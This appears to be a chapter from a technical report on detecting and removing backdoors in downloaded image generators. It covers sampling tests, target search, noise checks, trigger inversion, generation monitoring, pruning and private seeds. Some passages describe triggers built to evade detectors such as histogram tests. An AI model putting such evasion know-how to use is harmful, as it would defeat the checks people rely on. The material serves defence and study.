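A company that wants to keep using a downloaded generator can examine its outputs, its random inputs, or the model itself. It can also stop other people from influencing those inputs. The best choice depends on how much control the attacker is likely to have. For example, looking at a few hundred images may expose a backdoor that ordinary noise activates, but it will almost never expose one whose trigger only an insider could enter.

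### Sampling outputs

The simplest test is to generate many images and look at them. As before, if the activation probability is q, N independent images all miss the target with probability (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q ≈ 3/N

A company that sees no target in N images can therefore be 95% confident that q is below about 3/N. A thousand clean images put the limit at 0.3%, which still allows about 300 targets in a training set of 100,000 images. To lower the limit to one expected target in that set, the company would have to check 300,000 images, three times as many as it plans to use, so it would do better to check the 100,000 images themselves. A trial sample makes more sense for a live service because its images go straight to customers.

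The sample also has to match the way the company will use the model. In the tests by Aiken and colleagues, the least active version of TEMPO-Diffusion put a magenta square on 2.7% of the images in one of 40 traffic sign classes. Looking at 110 images of that class would give a 95% chance of seeing the square. But 110 images spread evenly over all the classes would include only two or three from that class, and the chance would fall to about 7%. Checking 110 images from every class (4,400 in total) would take a little over an hour at one image a second.

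If a program picks each image's seed from a list of 100,000, the company can generate and inspect the first image from every seed in about 28 hours, at one image per second. This removes all uncertainty for that prompt and those settings. With 2^32 possible seeds, the same check would take about 136 years. A company that always starts from one fixed seed is in the best position because a full rehearsal on the same software produces exactly the images it will get later.

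### Searching for a known target

Finding a backdoor's target output by sampling depends on luck, but a defender who can guess the target can search for it directly. The search starts from a random latent input and uses the model's gradients to adjust it in small steps, bringing the output closer to the guessed target.

Rawat and colleagues tried both approaches on their small generators. They drew a million outputs from each and recorded the squared distance between the devil's face and the nearest output, which they call Closest1M. They then ran the search from five random starting points and recorded the best match, which they call ReconD. When they had planted several triggers in separate attacks, they reported the one hardest to find.

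| Generator | Version | Nearest of a million samples (Closest1M) | Best match from search (ReconD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, MNIST | Clean | 1,820.4 | 820.64 |
| | Salem and colleagues' method | 1,824.3 | 0.081 |
| | TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.098 |
| | ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.002 |
| | ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.51 |
| VAE, MNIST | Clean | 1,756.9 | 961.12 |
| | TrAIL | 1,792.2 | 0.373 |
| | ReD | 1,760.0 | 0.027 |
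| | ReX | 1,756.9 | 0.024 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR10 | Clean | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| | Salem and colleagues' method | 337.3 | 0.218 |
| | TrAIL | 857.1 | 0.511 |
| | ReD | 1,069.1 | 0.002 |
| | ReX | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

None of the million samples looked like the devil's face. For eight of the eleven backdoored generators, the nearest sample was about as far from the target as the clean generator's nearest sample. The other three produced closer samples, but these were still further from the target than the best match the search found in the clean generator. A defender without a clean copy to compare against would have had little reason to be suspicious.

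By the 3/N rule, a million clean samples put q below three in a million. That bound is reassuring for a company that needs 100,000 images, but it would still allow about 66,000 targets from a model that produces 22 billion images, the figure cited earlier for Adobe's Firefly.

The search did much better, reproducing the target almost exactly in nine of the eleven backdoored generators. The gap between success and failure was so wide that the threshold would not need fine tuning.

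The ordinary search missed ReX on both DCGANs but worked on the VAE, perhaps because the VAE is much smaller. Rawat and colleagues suspect that separating the old and new units in the DCGANs leaves the search with gradients too weak to follow. They found a better search, which looks for inputs that make the added units respond strongly, but a defender would have to know which units the attacker added.

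The main weakness of the search is that the defender has to guess the target. A hospital could search for its own patients' scans, and a toy company for well-known offensive symbols, but an attacker can choose a target neither has thought of. The defender can search for general features instead of an exact picture, or for any output far from the normal ones, though clean generators also produce odd images.

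The tests in the table also used only triggers drawn from the ordinary sampling distribution. The vector of 100s is about 1,000 away from any ordinary starting point, and a search that starts among ordinary inputs might never reach it. The search also takes more computation for diffusion models, because each adjustment has to account for every denoising step.

### Checking the noise that comes in

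A service that accepts starting noise from customers can test it before using it. *DisDet* sorts the numbers in the noise into a 50-bin histogram and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to score how much it differs from the histogram of clean noise. It flags noise that scores more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise, a threshold that lets through more than 99.8% of clean inputs.

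On CIFAR10, the threshold was 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with a BadDiffusion trigger scored 0.269. The test detected every triggered input from both attacks on CIFAR10 and CelebA faces.

A trigger trained in the same study to pass the histogram test scored 0.025 on average, slightly below clean noise, and 99.9% of inputs containing it passed. The attack still produced horses from 82.0% of triggered inputs with DDPM and 80.1% with DDIM. The histogram test therefore works well only against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

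A histogram doesn't record where each number sits in the noise, so it can't show how the values are arranged. The white patch described earlier puts about 23 extra values between 0.7 and 1.1, where clean noise has about 327. Chance alone typically changes that count by 17, so a histogram test would probably miss the patch.

The trained trigger should be easier to catch by comparing inputs with one another. It uses the same blend as TrojDiff, in which fresh randomness has a weight of 0.6 and so supplies 36% (0.6²) of the variance. If the total variance matches that of clean noise, as the low score suggests, the fixed pattern must supply the other 64%. Two inputs with this trigger would have a correlation of about 0.64, whereas the correlation between two clean inputs of 3,072 numbers is rarely more than 0.05 from zero. A service that kept earlier inputs could therefore spot the trigger the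 second time it was used, but not the first.

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues detect triggered inputs by how the model responds to them. Their method copies the input noise several times, adds a little different random noise to each copy, and generates an image from each. An image encoder then measures how similar the images are. A triggered input should keep producing the target, while a clean one should give varied images. When the input is a prompt, the method adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" instead of noise.

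This test needs no access to the model's weights. Guan and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The AUC was between 0.96 and 1.00 for triggers in the noise and between 0.81 and 0.96 for attacks that use prompts. On CIFAR10-sized images, the test raised the time per image from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds.

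False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than these scores suggest. For noise triggers on CIFAR10, about 93% of the inputs the method flagged were triggered, and it flagged about 94% of the triggered ones. If half the test inputs carried a trigger, the method also flagged about 7% of clean inputs. At that rate, a service where one request in 10,000 is malicious would get about 700 false alarms for each malicious request.

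Clean images may also vary too little for the test to distinguish them from triggered ones. Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers with DDPM, whose later random draws change the image even if the starting noise barely changes. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, a tiny change in the starting noise may leave an ordinary image almost the same, so clean inputs could look suspicious.

Neither test suits TEMPO-Diffusion, so Aiken and colleagues did not run them. The victim's own software draws the noise that activates the backdoor, so *DisDet* has no abnormal input to find. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens when the targets are as varied as clean images, and TEMPO-Diffusion can put its patch on many different images. Predicted seeds cause a similar difficulty, because a trigger that the victim's program draws by itself has a normal histogram.

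### Looking inside the model

Someone with the model's files can look for signs of tampering without running it. Rawat and colleagues recommend checking for parallel paths, large blocks of zeros in the weights, unusually large constants in the early layers, and more capacity than the task seems to need. An inspector can also run the model on ordinary inputs and look for "sleeper" units that never activate, since these may respond only to a trigger.

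These checks complement the search for a known target. On the small generators, blocks of zeros in the weights revealed ReX even where the search had failed. On StyleGAN, the added layer's weights looked normal, and the researchers concluded that only a search for the target seemed able to detect the backdoor. A company that uses a model only through an online interface can't do any of this, so it could miss even the crude hard-coded branch.

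For diffusion models, An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, reconstructed the trigger from the network. Their method, called trigger inversion, uses the fact that a backdoored network removes some of the trigger at each step. Adding the trigger to the noise should therefore shift the network's prediction by a fixed fraction of the trigger. The method searches for a pattern τ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

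‖average of M(ε + τ) − λτ‖

Here ε is clean noise, M is the network's noise prediction at the first step of generation, and λ is the expected fraction, which the researchers set to 0.5 for DDPM. The defender doesn't need to know the target or have any training data.

The method then adds τ to fresh noise and generates a batch of images. If the model has a backdoor, the images should be nearly identical, so the method measures the average distance between pairs of them. It also measures how noisy they are, because a strange pattern tends to make a clean model produce poor images. A small classifier combines the two measurements, or the defender can set thresholds using clean models alone.

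An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. Detection was 98% accurate for TrojDiff and 100% for the other two, using a classifier trained on attacks other than the one being tested. This is strong evidence that the method works against triggers that shift the noise and always produce similar images. Attackers have since designed the fainter triggers described earlier to evade inversion. The method would probably also miss a backdoor tied to one exact noise vector, as in the seed-prediction attack, because there is no pattern that activates it when added to other noise.

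### Trigger inversion on TEMPO-Diffusion

Aiken and colleagues adapted Elijah to their own attack and tried to reconstruct the trigger 15 times on each dataset at each of four values of λ. They counted an attempt as successful if the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor more often than clean noise did.

| λ | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | CALISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
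| 0.50 (default) | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 1.00 | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The perfect score on GTSRB overstates how well the reconstructed triggers worked. At the default setting, they raised the activation rate by about 21 percentage points from a baseline of 13.5%, so roughly two images in three still looked normal. The baseline is also an average over three versions of the attack, one of which already activated in 21.9% of images from clean noise. That version's five attempts could have counted as successes even if the reconstructed triggers did nothing.

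Raising λ to 1 gave stronger triggers on all three datasets, with average increases of 33 to 60 points among the successful attempts. But a defender wouldn't know in advance that this setting was better.

The procedure is also slow because it tests one class at a time and generates 512 images for each reconstructed trigger. Five attempts for each of GTSRB's 43 classes would take 110,080 images. Plain sampling would need far fewer images here. The least active GTSRB version put the square on 7.8% of images with DDIM, so 37 images from each class, about 1,600 in all, would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Trigger inversion is more useful when the backdoor rarely activates in ordinary sampling. Neither method solves the problem if the patch is too subtle for a person to recognise.

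### Watching each image take shape

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model while it generates. It measures the average squared difference between the network's noise predictions at neighbouring steps. This difference stays fairly steady in ordinary generation, but in the paper's tests a trigger made it jump at certain steps, when the model shifted towards the attacker's target.

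An outside auditor can look for jumps in the noise predictions without seeing the model's weights, if the service provider supplies logs of those predictions and 500 clean examples for comparison. A fixed limit of three standard deviations was unreliable, so the method adjusts its limits to the normal variation. The provider can then retrain the model only at the steps where the jumps occurred. Wang and colleagues report that detection was on average 11% more accurate than earlier defences, and that the repair stopped 98.5% of triggered samples from working, with a mild loss of image quality.

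The method was designed for triggers in text prompts, so these results provide little evidence about triggers in the noise. It might also work on TEMPO-Diffusion, which likewise changes direction partway through generation and could leave a similar jump. If so, it would catch individual bad images even though ordinary noise caused them. It can't help with a GAN or a VAE, which produces the image in a single pass.

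### Pruning and further training

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, for example by pruning, which switches off parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely use. Rawat and colleagues measured the activity of the units in one early layer of their digit generators over 10,000 ordinary draws, then switched off the least active half. Ordinary digits changed little. The trigger no longer produced a proper devil's face in the TrAIL, ReD and ReX models, and with ReX it produced a digit again. But the backdoor planted by Salem and colleagues' method was almost unchanged.

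The other approach is to train a new network to copy the suspicious generator's ordinary outputs. This training never uses the trigger, so nothing teaches the copy to produce the target.

| Backdoor | Distance from target after copying | Average change in ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| ReD | 2,304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 2,314.3 | 24.1 |
| Salem and colleagues' method | 1,417.7 | 14.4 |

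The backdoor was gone in all four copies, but copying changed the ordinary digits far more than the attack had. ReD had changed them by an average squared distance of only 0.11, while copying changed them by 17.5, a typical error of about 0.15 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Rawat and colleagues also doubt that the method is practical for a model as large as StyleGAN, and a company with the computing power and skill to use it might not have needed to download a model.

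Copying does not remove anything the generator does in ordinary use, so a copy of a TEMPO-Diffusion model would learn to add magenta squares about as often as the original does.

Continuing to train the suspicious model takes less compute but is less reliable. When An and colleagues trained a BadDiffusion model further on 10% of the clean data, the trigger still worked nearly every time. They got much better results by training the model to respond to the reconstructed trigger as it does to clean noise. Twenty updates were enough to disable the real trigger, but they could then use their inversion method to find another pattern that produced the target. Adding ordinary training on clean images fixed this problem, and attack success fell by 99% on average with little loss of image quality. Images generated by the backdoored model worked as well as real ones for this training, provided they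 didn't contain the target.

### Taking control away

The easiest safeguard may be to draw the random numbers privately. An attacker who builds a backdoor around seed 42 gains nothing if the victim picks a long random seed after downloading the model. Rolling a die 25 times gives more than 2^64 possibilities, although some software uses only 32 bits of the seed. Even with 2^32 possible seeds, an attacker whose 16 triggers each match the first draw from a different seed would have about a one in 268 million chance of hitting the victim's seed. The victim can record the seed in a private file and still reproduce its images.

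Operating systems provide good seeds. Prabhu and colleagues describe how Unix-like systems collect unpredictable signals, such as heat noise and the timing of key presses, and use them to start a cryptographically secure random number generator. No practical program should be able to tell its output from true randomness. Ordinary image generation doesn't usually need a secure generator for every number, because a secret, unpredictable seed is enough against an attacker who never sees the raw draws. A secure generator matters more for a shared service, where a customer might otherwise work out the random number generator's state and predict the next person's image.

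The company should also write its own sampling code, or at least take it from a source unconnected with the model's publisher. This removes any fixed seed in the example script and any altered sampling program of the kind TrojDiff needs, but it doesn't protect against a malicious package elsewhere in the software. Logging a short fingerprint of every latent input would expose the simplest attack of that type, in which a function returns the same noise each time, because the fingerprints would repeat.

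A service that lets customers set the starting noise can remove most of that control by accepting only a short number from the customer, combining it with a secret, and using the result as the seed. The same number would always give the same image, but the customer couldn't choose the latent input. They could still try many numbers, so this works only if q is very small.

A company that can't change a known seed could rearrange the latent coordinates in a fixed, secret order. The numbers in a standard normal draw are independent and identically distributed, so reordering them wouldn't make ordinary images worse, but a trigger made for one specific draw would reach the generator scrambled. An all-zero trigger would still work, because reordering doesn't change it.

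Rawat and colleagues also warn about a supplier who prescribes an unusual sampling distribution, such as a mixture of many separate normal distributions. The mixture can have gaps where ordinary draws almost never fall, and an attacker can hide the trigger in one of them. The victim could sample many outputs as instructed without ever drawing the trigger. Testing the model on latent inputs from a wider distribution would cover some of the gaps, but choosing a model that uses a standard normal distribution is simpler.

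### Automatic protection for random numbers

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to protect the random numbers in machine-learning software. It scans a library's source code for functions that use randomness and, when the program runs, replaces the insecure ones with versions that follow set rules on seeding and algorithms. A second mode tests the quality of the random numbers during the run, which also helps when the source code isn't fully available.

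In tests on PyTorch, the first mode slowed programs moderately and the second significantly. Testing only some of the numbers, or testing them in the background, reduced the slowdown.

RNGGuard should stop weak default seeds and many cases of tampering, although it was designed for attacks on training, not for backdoored generators. Its statistical tests could detect noise with too many positive numbers. They would have more trouble with a malicious function that always returns the same normal-looking draw, because each copy passes a test of its distribution. RNGGuard has no effect on a trigger that good random numbers sometimes produce, because the attacker relies on the same ordinary noise that RNGGuard ensures.

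### What each measure leaves open

| Measure | Control it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at sampled outputs | No control, if targets are frequent; a fixed or short list of seeds, if the test uses the same ones | Rare targets, and triggers that somebody enters deliberately |
| Searching for a known target | Any level, if the defender guesses the target | Unknown targets, and some ReX models |
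| Testing the incoming noise | Full or partial control, if the trigger is crude | Trained triggers, small patches, predicted seeds and ordinary noise |
| Trigger inversion | Full or partial control, if one pattern always gives similar images | Faint triggers, single draws and some backdoors that ordinary noise activates |
| Pruning or copying the model | Any level at which the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary use | Targets that ordinary draws produce, and some large models |
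| A private seed and independent sampling code | Knowledge of the seed, or a seed set through sample code | Insiders, malicious packages and ordinary noise |
| Refusing noise and latent settings from outside | Full or partial control by customers | Insiders, malicious packages and ordinary noise |

Keeping the seed private takes almost no effort and defeats the seed-prediction attack, but the weights still encode the target output, so the company could still be harmed if the trigger became public. To prevent that, the company has to remove the backdoor or stop using the model.
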